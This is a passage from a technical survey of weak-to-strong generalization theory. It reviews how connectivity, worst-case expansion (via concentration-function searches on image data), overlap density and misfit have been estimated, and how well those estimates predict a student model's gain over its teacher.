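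The estimates depend heavily on the choice of classifier. For DomainNet images of the same class in different domains, the error is 27% with the first classifier and under 5% with CLIP. The lower error limits how large the true overlap can be, so most of the 27% must come from the weaker classifier, which had to learn from the few images in two groups. Shen and colleagues therefore advise reading the numbers as relative, but even their order can change with the classifier. On DomainNet, links between classes are stronger than links between domains when measured with the first classifier, and weaker when measured with CLIP.

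The bias is also the opposite of the film-review oracle's, because a poor classifier overstates the links between groups, while a poor paraphraser understates them.

### How well connectivity tracked accuracy

Shen and colleagues compared their estimates with accuracy on the 12 possible transfers from one DomainNet domain to another. They calculated two ratios by dividing the links between domains, and the links between classes, by the links between groups that differ in both domain and class. They then fitted a formula with these ratios to each transfer's improvement over the worst transfer to the same target domain. R² measures the fit, where 1 is perfect and negative values are possible because the formula has no free constant.

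| Method | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| SwAV | Contrastive | 0.78 |
| MoCo-V2 | Contrastive | 0.79 |
| MoCo-V3 | Contrastive | 0.60 |
| DANN | Makes the domains hard to tell apart | 0.23 to 0.51 |
| SENTRY | Self-training | −0.20 to 0.22 |

The fit for contrastive methods is good, but it is based on few data points. Training on photographs and testing on sketches involves the same cross-domain link as the reverse, so the 12 transfers provide estimates of only six different links. The formula is also extremely sensitive to the cross-domain ratio. For SwAV, it raises the ratio to the power 14.9, so a 5% increase in the ratio doubles the predicted improvement. The ratios estimated from scratch only range from 1.04 to 1.20, and an error of one percentage point in one of the underlying estimates can easily change them by 4% or 5%.

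The cross-domain ratio matches transfer accuracy for some pairs of domains but not others. Photographs and paintings have the highest ratio, and SwAV transfers well between them, with 67% accuracy from paintings to photographs. When sketches are the target, clip art has the highest ratio of the three sources but the lowest accuracy (34%), while photographs have the lowest ratio but the highest accuracy (44%). The ratio for links between classes does predict higher accuracy from photographs than from clip art, but it has a much smaller exponent.

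The poor fit for SENTRY matters most for weak-to-strong learning. SENTRY is a self-training method, in which a model learns from its own predictions on the new domain, so it is the closest of the five methods to a student learning from a teacher's labels. But several of its training runs collapsed to about 2% accuracy, roughly chance level with 40 classes, so the poor fit may reflect unstable training.

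Shen and colleagues also changed the connectivity deliberately, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They took four Living-17 classes whose two domains were fairly easy to tell apart and trained a classifier to do so. Then they pretrained the contrastive model only on the images whose domain was most obvious, which presumably contribute least to the links between domains. For all five subset sizes, accuracy on the new domain was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size. It was also lower than with the images whose domain was least obvious. Selecting images this way could also change other things, such as how varied the poses are, but the result makes it more plausible that links between domains help cause the transfer.

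### How connectivity differs from c

Connectivity is an average over two whole groups, so it involves no search for the worst case. It depends only on the data and the augmentations, not on a student or its mistake set. Estimating it requires the true class and domain of every image, but no weak labels. Two domains could have strong links on average even if the images that a student gets wrong have none.

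In weak-to-strong terms, the labelled domain corresponds to the covered inputs, the new domain to the uncovered inputs, and the teacher is always right. Connectivity is therefore relevant to coverage expansion, but this setting cannot be used to test pseudolabel correction because there are no wrong labels.

Shen and colleagues did not use their estimates to calculate an error bound. Their theorem contains unspecified constants, so it does not give a numerical bound. It also assumes that links form at random, with the same probability for every pair of images from the same two groups, a setting they describe as highly stylized.

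### Weak-to-strong experiments on images since 2025

As of December 2026, no weak-to-strong study seems to have repeated either method on ordinary photographs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a suitable pair of models, with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the teacher and DINO, a much stronger pretrained network, as the student. For images, it reports accuracies and the share of the gap between the weak and strong models that the student closes. These results show how much the student improves, but not whether neighbours are the reason. The only direct estimate of c for a weak-to-strong student on images appears to come from microscope images of cell nuclei.

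The direct test suggested earlier for mathematics problems would also work with this teacher and student, with augmentation in place of rewording. A tester could augment each photograph that AlexNet mislabels until AlexNet labels it correctly, then compare the student's answers to the two versions. Augmentation takes far less computation than paraphrasing, so the tester could generate hundreds of versions of each photograph and estimate how much link weight leads to a correct label, as robust expansion requires. The main difficulty would be making sure that the augmented images still show the true class. The crops in contrastive training can keep as little as 8% of an image, which may not include the object at all.

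## Searching for the worst-expanding sets in image data

The film-review check looked for the worst student by training five and keeping the lowest ratio. A more direct approach is to search for a set with few neighbours, without training any model. Researchers have done this for images while studying adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They wanted to know how robust any image classifier could be, which depends on almost the same quantity as expansion. Their work does not discuss weak-to-strong learning, so the connection to it is an inference.

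### The concentration function

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a set E of images. An attacker who may change an image by a distance of up to ε succeeds on every image in E and on every image within ε of E. Together these images form the neighbourhood E_ε, and the larger it is, the less robust the classifier. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the smallest neighbourhood that a set of a given size can have. This is the concentration function:

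h(s, ε) = the smallest P(E_ε) among all sets E with P(E) ≥ s.

If h(5%, ε) were 90%, every classifier with an error of 5% or more would be vulnerable to attack on at least 90% of images. Theorists had proved results of this kind for idealized data, such as points on a high-dimensional sphere. Mahloujifar and colleagues wanted to know whether the same is true of real images.

| Concentration | Expansion |
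|---|---|
| Error region, E | Mistake set, U |
| The whole population of images | Both groups, A and B |
| Share of images in E | P(U given B) |
| Minimum size, s | Threshold, q |
| Images within ε of E | Neighbourhood, N(U) |
| Smallest h(s, ε)/s over all sizes s above q | c |

The last row uses the scale of Wei and colleagues, on which c is never below 1.

The concentration function does not exactly match the expansion conditions in the weak-to-strong theorems. It does not use weak labels, so it cannot separate good points from bad ones. It also pools all the classes, while the theorems require expansion within each class.

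A small expansion value is encouraging for research on robustness but a problem for weak-to-strong learning. If a set containing 5% of the images has few neighbours outside it, a classifier could be wrong on exactly those images and robust almost everywhere else, so robust classifiers remain possible. In weak-to-strong learning, a student could repeat the teacher's mistakes on such a set and still give most neighbouring images the same label.

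### Why the search uses simple sets

Calculating h exactly would require knowing the whole population and searching through every possible set of images. Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the population with a sample and considered only sets with a simple shape.

If any set were allowed, the ratio measured on a sample would always be about 1 and therefore useless, because sampled images have almost no neighbours among themselves. A region with a simple shape, such as a ball, avoids this problem because it also contains points outside the sample. The tester calculates the distance from each sampled image to the region and counts the image as a neighbour if the distance is at most ε, so no neighbourhood oracle is needed.

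However, the nearest point in the region may be a meaningless image that never occurs in the data, so the measured neighbourhood can include images with no real neighbour in the set. Apart from sampling error, the measured neighbourhood is at least as large as the one that real images form.

The sample estimate is reliable only if both the sets and their neighbourhoods have low complexity. As with the robust points of a student, a simple set can have a complicated neighbourhood. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose shapes that keep their form when enlarged, as a ball does. They also tried sets defined by a neural network, where they could not control the complexity of the neighbourhoods. For those sets, the results on new images differed greatly from the results on the images used for the search.

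With enough balls or rectangles, a tester can approximate any set. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true h as the number of shapes T grows, if the sample has at least T⁴ images. They used up to 75 rectangles for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour pictures. The theorem requires about 32 million images for T = 75, so its guarantee is asymptotic and doesn't cover a sample of this size.

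Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, split the total error of such an estimate into three parts:

- **Modelling error:** the worst set may not have one of the chosen shapes.
- **Sampling error:** the sample differs from the population.
- **Optimization error:** the search may miss the worst set of the chosen shape.

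In the film-review check, Lang and colleagues have no modelling error, because their theorems require expansion only for sets that students generate. In the concentration work, by contrast, restricting the sets is a computational shortcut. Lang and colleagues' Theorem D.1 addresses the sampling error. Nothing controls the optimization error, which is the one a better search could reduce.

### How the searches work

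Mahloujifar and colleagues wrote two search procedures. The first, for changes of at most ε to each colour value, looks for a set far from where images are dense, because a set near a dense cluster soon absorbs the cluster when it grows.

1. Measure each image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, and rank the images from most to least densely surrounded.
2. Take a fraction of the images from the dense end and sort them into T clusters.
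3. Put a box (a rectangle in many dimensions) around each cluster, and enlarge each box by ε on every side.
4. Let E be everything outside the enlarged boxes. All of E's neighbours are then outside the original boxes.
5. Repeat with other fractions to find the set with the smallest neighbourhood that still contains a share s of the images.

The second procedure limits the Euclidean length of the change and builds E from balls centred on training images, adding one at a time. At each step it tries many centres and radii and picks the ball that adds the fewest images to the neighbourhood beyond those it adds to E.

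Prescott and colleagues used a simpler shape, the half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Each image's score is the sum of its colour values weighted by a vector w, and the set E contains the images whose score is below a threshold. If each colour value can change by at most ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the neighbourhood of E is another half-space with a higher threshold.

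When w has length 1, its absolute weights sum to 1 if all the weight is on one colour value, and to about 55 if the weight is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Prescott and colleagues search for the best direction, which combines a small sum with scores that vary widely between images.

1. Find the principal components of the training images, which are the directions along which they vary most, in descending order.
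2. Raise the weights of each component to various powers, keeping their signs, and rescale the result to length 1. Higher powers concentrate the weight on fewer colour values.
3. For each resulting direction, set the threshold so that E contains a share s of the images.
4. Count the images in the neighbourhood and keep the direction with the lowest count.

This procedure is also a heuristic, but Prescott and colleagues tested it on data with a known answer. For 784 independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1, half-spaces along one axis are the worst-expanding sets. With s = 5% and ε = 1, the smallest possible neighbourhood is 25.95%. The half-space search found a set of 5.2% with a neighbourhood of 26.4%. The box search found a set of 6.2% with a neighbourhood of 89.8%, which implies an expansion of about 14, but the true value is about 5.

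### Results on digits and small photographs

Both groups ran their searches on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They chose s to match the error of the best classifiers at the time, 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10. The table shows the size of each set and its neighbourhood on test images, with the ratio in brackets. Changes are fractions of the full brightness range.

| Dataset | Largest change per value | Boxes | Half-space |
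|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% (3.0) | 1.22% → 1.35% (1.1) |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.11% → 5.89% (5.3) | 1.24% → 1.52% (1.2) |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% (6.3) | 1.25% → 1.75% (1.4) |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% (8.2) | 1.27% → 1.98% (1.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% (1.4) | 5.14% → 5.28% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% (2.3) | 5.22% → 5.68% (1.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% (3.1) | 5.22% → 6.28% (1.2) |
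| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% (5.5) | 5.19% → 7.34% (1.4) |

The measured expansion ratio depends heavily on the choice of search. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the boxes give a ratio of 3.05, just above the 3 that the theorem of Wei and colleagues requires, while the half-space gives 1.20. If their bound applied at 1.20, it would be about ten times the teacher's error.

On Lang and colleagues' scale, the half-space's neighbourhood covers 1.06 of the 94.78 percentage points outside the half-space, an expansion of 0.011. If the half-space were the set of a teacher's mistakes, the older condition would require an expansion of more than 0.055. The gap is too large to be sampling noise, since the neighbourhood's size varied by only about 0.13 points between repeated splits of the data.

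These numbers are only upper bounds on the minimum expansion. Finding a set with few neighbours proves that expansion is low, and a fresh test sample is enough to confirm it. Proving that expansion is high requires showing that no other set expands less, which takes a sampling guarantee that holds for every set at once. With the inequality that Prescott and colleagues use for half-spaces, a margin of one percentage point on CIFAR-10 would require about 23 billion images, and the result still would not cover other shapes. The error bounds in weak-to-strong learning need high expansion, which a search cannot prove.

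### Trained classifiers and optimized sets

In the same work, Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their sets with the mistakes of a classifier that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to images. The comparison shows how far a trained model's mistakes can be from the worst case. The classifier's error rate gives the size of its mistake set. As long as small changes do not alter an image's true class, the share of images on which an attack succeeds gives a lower limit on the size of that set's neighbourhood.

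| Set | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of the trained classifier | 1.20% → 10.70% (8.9) | 12.70% → 52.96% (4.2) |
| Boxes of similar size | 1.35% → 8.28% (6.1) | 14.22% → 29.21% (2.1) |
| Half-space | 1.25% → 1.75% (1.4) | 5.22% → 6.28% (1.2) |

The half-space for CIFAR-10 is smaller than the other two sets, but this probably does not explain its low ratio, because smaller sets grow by a larger factor, at least in the Gaussian case.

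A better classifier from around 2021 had an error of about 8% and resisted attack on 66% of CIFAR-10 images. The ratio for its mistakes is therefore about 34/8, or 4.3, almost the same as for the earlier classifier. The optimized search found sets that grow by a factor of only 1.2, but a tester who trained five such classifiers and kept the lowest ratio would probably report a value near 4 and conclude that the older theorem's requirement of 3 was met.

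Retraining five students may therefore give a poor estimate of the worst case in text too. Nobody has measured the gap for film reviews, and it could be smaller there because the students are simple linear classifiers.

The attack complicates the comparison between the two kinds of set because it links a correctly classified image to an altered copy that the classifier gets wrong. Such copies may never occur in the data. If a neighbourhood contained only natural images, the classifiers' mistakes would probably expand less than these ratios suggest.

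### Mistakes that no sensible student would make

The worst-expanding set is relevant only if some student could plausibly misclassify it. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, criticize the earlier searches on this ground. For two Gaussian clouds, one per class, they prove that the worst-expanding set is a half-space at the far edge of one cloud. Those points are the furthest from the other class, so almost any learning method would classify them correctly. Real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the clouds.

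Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to images that people find ambiguous. They used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which several people had labelled each image. An image's label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 90% say "dog", the official label, and 10% say "cat", the uncertainty is 0.2. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 across all test images but between 0.17 and 0.23 across the images that the best robust classifiers got wrong. Zhang and Evans searched again, using unions of boxes or balls, and required the set's average uncertainty to be at least 0.17.

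| Permitted change | Any set | Ambiguous sets only |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per value | 4.8% → 7.6% (1.6) | 4.9% → 9.0% (1.9) |
| 16/255 per value | 5.3% → 12.1% (2.3) | 4.8% → 16.2% (3.4) |
| Euclidean length 1.5 | 5.7% → 8.2% (1.4) | 5.7% → 17.1% (3.0) |

The restriction raises the ratio in every case and doubles it in the last. But it only loosely describes what classifiers get wrong, and other sets that satisfy it may have even fewer neighbours.

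For weak-to-strong learning, the realistic worst case probably lies between the optimized sets and the retrained students. Lang and colleagues restrict their class to students that the training procedure can produce, which serves the same purpose as the restriction to ambiguous images. Their restriction is more principled, but it makes the search much harder because nobody has a formula for the sets that training can generate.

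### Pixel distance and meaning

The low ratios also depend on measuring distance in pixels. In the extreme case, a half-space depends on a single colour value, so E might contain the pictures whose top left corner is darkest. Changing every value by up to 8 steps out of 255 adds only pictures whose corner is already almost as dark. Cropping, flipping or dimming a picture could add many more, so a set like this would probably expand far more with augmentation-based neighbourhoods. Nobody seems to have run the search with them.

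The ratio also depends on the permitted distance. In the image-generator experiment by Wei and colleagues, the furthest pairs that still counted as neighbours differed by about 23 brightness steps (root mean square) per colour value, and the ratio was 3.2. The largest Euclidean change that Mahloujifar and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 4.5 steps. Their balls grew from 5.1% to 6.6%, a ratio of 1.3. So some of the difference between the two ratios comes from the radius rather than the images.

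A low ratio for small pixel changes is therefore weak evidence against expansion under paraphrase or augmentation. It does show that expansion cannot be assumed when neighbours are defined as points within a small distance, one of the definitions Lang and colleagues suggest for a network's internal representation.

### A direct search over film-review students

The half-space search would be fairly easy to adapt to the film reviews. With two classes and a linear student, the reviews of one class that the student classifies correctly all lie on one side of a flat boundary in the embedding space. Searching over half-spaces is therefore the same as searching over linear students, but doesn't require training them.

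For Theorem B.1, the tester would try many directions and set each threshold so that, say, 95% of the good reviews fall on the correct side. The tester would then count how many rewritten bad reviews also fall on that side and keep the direction with the fewest. A short list of directions, such as the principal components and their powers, would limit the overfitting that makes an exact search over all linear classifiers useless. The tester would still have to measure the chosen direction on reviews not used in the search. With 110 mislabelled negative reviews, an even split would leave only 55 for this measurement, so the estimate would be rough.

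The search would also need a rule to exclude students that training would never produce, since near-copies of the keyword rule have almost no expansion. One option is to consider only classifiers with weights no larger than those of the five trained students and training loss nearly as low. If the lowest ratio for the negative reviews stayed close to 0.85 under that rule, the published value would be much more convincing. If it fell below about 0.53, Theorem B.1 would no longer give an informative bound, even for a perfectly robust student.

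## Overlap density: finding the points through which correction spreads

The searches over image data look for sets that correct labels can hardly reach. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala instead look for training inputs from which correct labels can spread to the teacher's mistakes. They propose that a student's gain depends on how many of these inputs a dataset contains, and they give a way to find them without true labels.

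### Easy and hard patterns

An easy pattern is something in an input that both teacher and student can use to classify it. Only the student can use a hard pattern. Leaving aside inputs with neither pattern, this gives three groups:

- **Easy-only points** contain just an easy pattern.
- **Hard-only points** contain just a hard pattern.
- **Overlap points** contain both, and their share of the data is the overlap density.

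A teacher might recognize the word "horrible" and guess when a review doesn't contain it. "Horrible acting" is then an easy-only point, and "I would rather have watched the car park" is a hard-only point. A review containing both sentences is an overlap point. The teacher labels it correctly because of the word "horrible", so the student trains on the harder sentence with a correct label.

Suppose 100 negative reviews make jokes like this. If 30 of them also contain the keyword, the teacher gets those right and about half of the other 70, so about 65 of the 100 labels are correct. A student that follows the majority can learn that such jokes signal a negative review and then classify reviews without the keyword. With no overlap points, only about 50 labels would be correct, and the student would have no majority to learn from.

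Most wrong labels here fall on inputs that lack an easy pattern, not on inputs with a misleading keyword as in the film-review experiment.

The argument does not show that the student will learn the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues assume that the teacher's labels depend only on the easy pattern, so a student that ignores the hard pattern can reproduce every label, just as the bag-of-words classifier copied the keyword rule. Overlap points let the student learn the hard pattern, but whether it does depends on how it is built and trained. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a forum post about a software version of the method, raises the related worry, which it does not test, that a student trained almost entirely on overlap points may pick up the teacher's biases.

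### A bound for hard-only points

Shin and colleagues adapt the bound for covered inputs by assuming robust expansion from correctly labelled overlap points to mislabelled hard-only points. For one class, write

- α_h for the teacher's error on hard-only points,
- w_h for the student's weak error on hard-only points,
- w_o and ρ_o for the student's weak error and non-robust share on correctly labelled overlap points.

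The theorem then gives

true error on hard-only points ≤ w_h + α_h − 2cα_h(1 − w_o − ρ_o).

The first two terms are the trivial bound, and the last subtracts the corrections that expansion forces. As before, the bound applies only if the student disagrees with the teacher, or is non-robust, on at most a share 1 − q − α_o of the overlap points, where α_o is the teacher's error on those points.

For example, suppose the teacher mislabels 40 of 100 hard-only points. The student corrects 32 of those but gets 6 correctly labelled points wrong, so w_h is 38% and the student's true error is 14%. If the student is fully robust and right on 95% of the correctly labelled overlap points, then c can be at most 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. With that value the bound is 0.38 + 0.40 − 0.64 = 14%, which equals the true error for the same reason as in the film-review check.

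A companion theorem covers hard-only points that the teacher did not label. It is a version of Theorem B.3, the bound that uses expansion in only one direction.

A tester with true labels and known groups could measure every term except c, q and ρ_o by counting. Shin and colleagues never estimate those three, and they do not put measured numbers into the bound for any real dataset. They test the mechanism through the student's accuracy instead.

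The formula also leaves out overlap density. Since c compares shares of groups, the bound is the same whether overlap points make up 1% of the data or 50%. The abstract describes the gain as a function of overlap density, but the theorem only shows that overlap points can spread correct labels if they expand. The argument for having many overlap points, that a student needs enough examples to learn a hard pattern, is informal.

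### Detecting overlap points

Real inputs do not come divided into easy and hard patterns, so the detection algorithm has to infer the groups.

1. Record the teacher's confidence in each label, meaning the highest probability it gives to any class.
2. Sort these scores and use change-point detection, a statistical method for finding where a sequence shifts, to choose a threshold. Inputs below it count as hard-only, on the grounds that a teacher without an easy pattern should be unsure.
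3. Compare each remaining input with every hard-only point, using the cosine similarity of the student network's last-layer activations. Ignore the sign and keep the largest value as the overlap score.
4. Sort the overlap scores and find a second threshold in the same way. Inputs above it count as overlap points and those below it as easy-only.

The algorithm uses no true labels beyond those that trained the teacher. Shin and colleagues chose this similarity score after trying several others, including averages and Euclidean distance, but they do not state the criterion they used to choose it. If it was the student's accuracy, true labels influenced the design indirectly.

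A method that looks for one change point will find one even if the data have no groups. Suppose the confidence scores are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The split that best separates two averages is in the middle, at 75%, so the method labels half of the inputs hard-only. If the overlap scores of the rest are also evenly spread, the method splits those in half too and labels a quarter of the dataset "overlap".

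Low confidence is also an imperfect sign of a hard-only point. A teacher may have low confidence because a review contains two conflicting keywords or because the review makes no sense. A teacher may also be wrong with high confidence, as the keyword rule is in the "incredible burden" example.

Shin and colleagues prove a guarantee for data made of Gaussian clouds. The probability that an easy-only point scores at least as high as an overlap point is at most

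exp(−min(3m² / (16dv² + 18vm), m / (8v))),

where m is the squared length of the average hard pattern, d the number of dimensions and v the noise variance. In their own synthetic experiments d is 40 and v is 5. At those values the bound falls below 5% only if m is at least about 180. Each of the 20 hard features would then need an average of around 3, against a noise standard deviation of 2.2. The guarantee is therefore useful only for hard patterns that stand out clearly.

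### Choosing among data sources

The detector can guide the purchase of unlabelled data. In each round the buyer takes a batch from one source, has the teacher label it and counts the detected overlap points. The next batch comes from the source with the highest value of

detected overlap share + √(2 ln T / n),

where T is the total number of rounds and n is how often the buyer has tried that source. The second term favours sources with few trials, which may be better than they have looked so far.

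With two sources whose batches contain exactly 90% and 10% overlap points, this rule takes 21 of 25 batches from the better one. About 77% of the data it collects are overlap points, compared with 50% under random choice. Shin and colleagues also prove that the rule's shortfall relative to always using the best source shrinks over time. After 25 rounds, however, their bound on the shortfall is about 1.0, above the largest possible value here, 0.8.

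As printed, the algorithm sets new thresholds for every batch. That makes sources hard to compare, because a batch containing only overlap points would still split into three groups.

### Experiments with language models

Shin and colleagues used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to teach a linear classifier built on the fixed representations of Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. They ran the detector on 19 text datasets and built training sets with 0% to 100% detected overlap points. The training sets from each dataset were all the same size, which could be no larger than the smaller of its overlap and non-overlap groups.

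The table shows five of the datasets, with averages over 20 runs. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap | Size of each mixture | Hard-only share of non-overlap inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | 744 | 407 | 3,850 | 1,150 | 35% |
| SST2 (film-review sentences) | 984 | 892 | 3,125 | 1,876 | 48% |
| PAWS (recognizing paraphrases) | 1,808 | 2,529 | 663 | 663 | 58% |
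| DREAM (questions about dialogues) | 261 | 777 | 1,504 | 1,037 | 75% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 499 | 2,957 | 1,545 | 1,545 | 86% |

The student's accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlap points. On some datasets it approached the accuracy of the same model trained on true labels. On others it stayed close to the teacher's, and in what Shin and colleagues call the low-overlap regime it fell below the teacher's. They present accuracy curves but no correlation or other summary across the 19 datasets.

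The design cannot separate overlap from label quality. The teacher was unsure of about 86% of the labels in a HellaSwag mixture without overlap points, but of none in a mixture of only overlap points. Raising the overlap share therefore also removes the least reliable labels, which could improve the student even if hard patterns played no part. Filtering out unreliable labels also helped the student in Shi and colleagues' mathematics experiment. A better control would replace overlap points with easy-only ones, so that the teacher is confident about every label in both mixtures.

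The low-overlap regime also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. Shin and colleagues attribute this regime to too few overlap points or to noisy detection. If accuracy rises with detected overlap, that supports the mechanism, but if it doesn't, detection errors may be the reason. Only a separate check of the detector could distinguish such errors from evidence against the hypothesis.

To test source selection, they divided each dataset into two artificial sources with 90% and 10% detected overlap. Over 25 rounds, their rule produced better students than random sampling on Amazon Polarity and DREAM. Sprocket Lab's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens* (2025), a summary by the researchers' group, describes the rule as consistently finding the source with more overlap. The original paper, however, warns that such gains will not always appear. Because the researchers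 used the detector to create the two sources, the test also does not show whether natural sources differ enough for the rule to help.

### Experiments with hand-written rules

In a second set of experiments, the teacher was Snorkel, a statistical model that combines the votes of several weak labelling rules. The student was a four-layer neural network, and the nine datasets came from WRENCH, a weak-supervision benchmark. On many but not all of the datasets, the student began to outperform the teacher as the overlap share rose.

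The detector was unstable on some of these datasets. Among 10,000 IMDb film reviews, it found 4,485 overlap points on average, with a standard deviation of 2,621 across runs. The number of hard-only points varied even more. Since the sizes of these groups depend so much on the random seed, the groups are unlikely to reflect a fixed property of the reviews.

Shin and colleagues argue that overlap is such a property, because overlap points found with a neural network were also useful for training XGBoost, a decision-tree method, and the trend was similar to that in the main experiments. But the first threshold depends only on the teacher's confidence, which is the same for both students, so the benefit would also transfer to XGBoost if it came mostly from discarding uncertain labels.

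### Synthetic controls

The synthetic experiments give the clearest support, because the true groups are known. Shin and colleagues generated Gaussian data with 20 easy and 20 hard features, and set the hard features to zero for the teacher. The teacher and student were both logistic regression models. The student trained only on overlap points, starting with a few and adding five at a time.

Most of the student's gain over the teacher came on hard-only test points, as the mechanism predicts. On easy-only points, the student performed worse than the teacher at first and gradually caught up. Adding easy-only or hard-only training points instead did not produce the gain, so a larger training set alone does not explain it.

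They also simulated detection errors. Mixing hard-only points in with the overlap points slowed learning considerably, because the hard-only points had nearly random labels. A few easy-only points did little harm, but at error rates of 30% or more the student relied too heavily on the easy features and its accuracy fell. This suggests that, at least in this simple setting, the proportion of overlap points matters as well as their number.

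### Detected overlap and expansion

Overlap density can be high even when there is almost no expansion. The theorem requires that many of the mislabelled hard-only points have an overlap point as a neighbour, but the detector checks whether each candidate overlap point resembles at least one hard-only point. Suppose 100 overlap points all resemble the same hard-only point, and the teacher has mislabelled 100 hard-only points. All 100 overlap points get high scores, but they are neighbours of at most 1% of the mislabelled points, so c is at most about 0.01.

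The similarity score also ignores class. The detector uses the absolute value of the similarity, so two inputs whose representations point in opposite directions count as a close match. This makes sense in the Gaussian model, where the two classes are mirror images, because it finds the hard pattern in either class. But expansion requires neighbours with the same true label, so a high score is not evidence that a correct label could spread from one input to the other.

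The detector also does not test whether the student treats similar inputs alike. Detected overlap is therefore a predictor of the gain that is motivated by expansion but does not measure it. To connect the two, a tester could take hard-only points that the teacher mislabels, find nearby overlap points of the same class, and compare the student's labels. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have done this.

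### How much data the student needs

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) fills part of the gap in the original argument by following gradient descent in a small network. Each input consists of two signals and a patch of noise. A hard signal can appear with either sign in the same class, so a linear teacher's responses to it cancel and the teacher gets half of the hard-only points wrong. The student's nonlinear units can learn the two signs separately.

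They prove that gradient descent can teach the student the hard signal from the teacher's labels if, among other conditions, the overlap share p is large enough relative to the hard-only share. When training data are scarce, success depends on whether n·p², where n is the number of training inputs, exceeds a threshold set by the noise and the strength of the hard signal. Halving the overlap density p therefore means the student needs four times as much data.

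At the same overlap density, a student's gain over its teacher can vary with the amount of data. In a simulation, Oh and colleagues kept the overlap share at 30% and changed only the number of training inputs. The teacher's accuracy was 85.1%. With 75 inputs, the student's accuracy stayed close to the teacher's, and with 2,000 it was much higher. With 20,000, the student became almost perfect early in training but then lost its gain as it fitted the teacher's mistakes.

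They found a weaker version of this pattern with images. They took handwritten digits from MNIST, dimmed digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their brightness, added noise around the edges, and joined the digits into pairs that were both even or both odd. The task was to tell even pairs from odd ones. Two bright digits make an easy-only point, two dim digits make a hard-only point, and one of each makes an overlap point. If all digits are equally common, about 48% of the pairs are overlap points. The teacher was a small neural network and the student was a larger convolutional one.

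| Training pairs for the student | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points over five runs, so the rise and fall are only suggestive.

A student can also improve on its teacher without any overlap points. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses inputs spread evenly over a sphere, with no easy or hard groups. The teacher and student networks differ only in width. If training stops at the right time, the student can reach a much lower error than a sufficiently wide teacher.

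### What detection without true labels can establish

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a limit that bears on any detector of this kind. They construct two versions of the truth that fit the same inputs, teacher labels and student predictions. In one, the student's mean squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's, and in the other it is 1 higher. No procedure can tell the two apart without true labels or further assumptions. The proof concerns linear students that predict numbers, so it does not directly cover the classification tasks above.

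Overlap detection also assumes that low confidence means an input lacks easy patterns and that similar representations mean inputs share hard ones. A tester could check the first assumption with true labels for 200 inputs from each detected group, enough to estimate the teacher's accuracy in that group to within about seven percentage points. If it holds, then on a task with two balanced classes the teacher's accuracy should be near 50% for the hard-only points and much higher for the overlap points.

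## Predicting the student's gain from representations without true labels

A tester can compute overlap density without true labels, but it does not measure expansion. Other theories of weak-to-strong learning lead to quantities that do not involve neighbours. A tester can compute them from the two models' predictions or internal representations, without generating paraphrases or searching for the worst student. These quantities rest on different assumptions, and most of the theory behind them concerns tasks where the label is a number.

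### Misfit and the gain it guarantees

Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs. It is the counterpart of weak error for numerical labels, such as how well a molecule dissolves. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's true error ≤ teacher's true error − misfit,

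with both errors also measured as mean squared differences. The student's gain is then at least the misfit.

The student must choose from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Linear functions on a fixed representation form such a set. The true function must also belong to the set (realizability), and training must find the function in the set closest to the teacher.

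The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between their predictions. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher. The truth is also in the set, so the whole line segment from the student to the truth is too. If the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a short step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher, but the student is already the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem gives teacher's error ≥ misfit + student's error.

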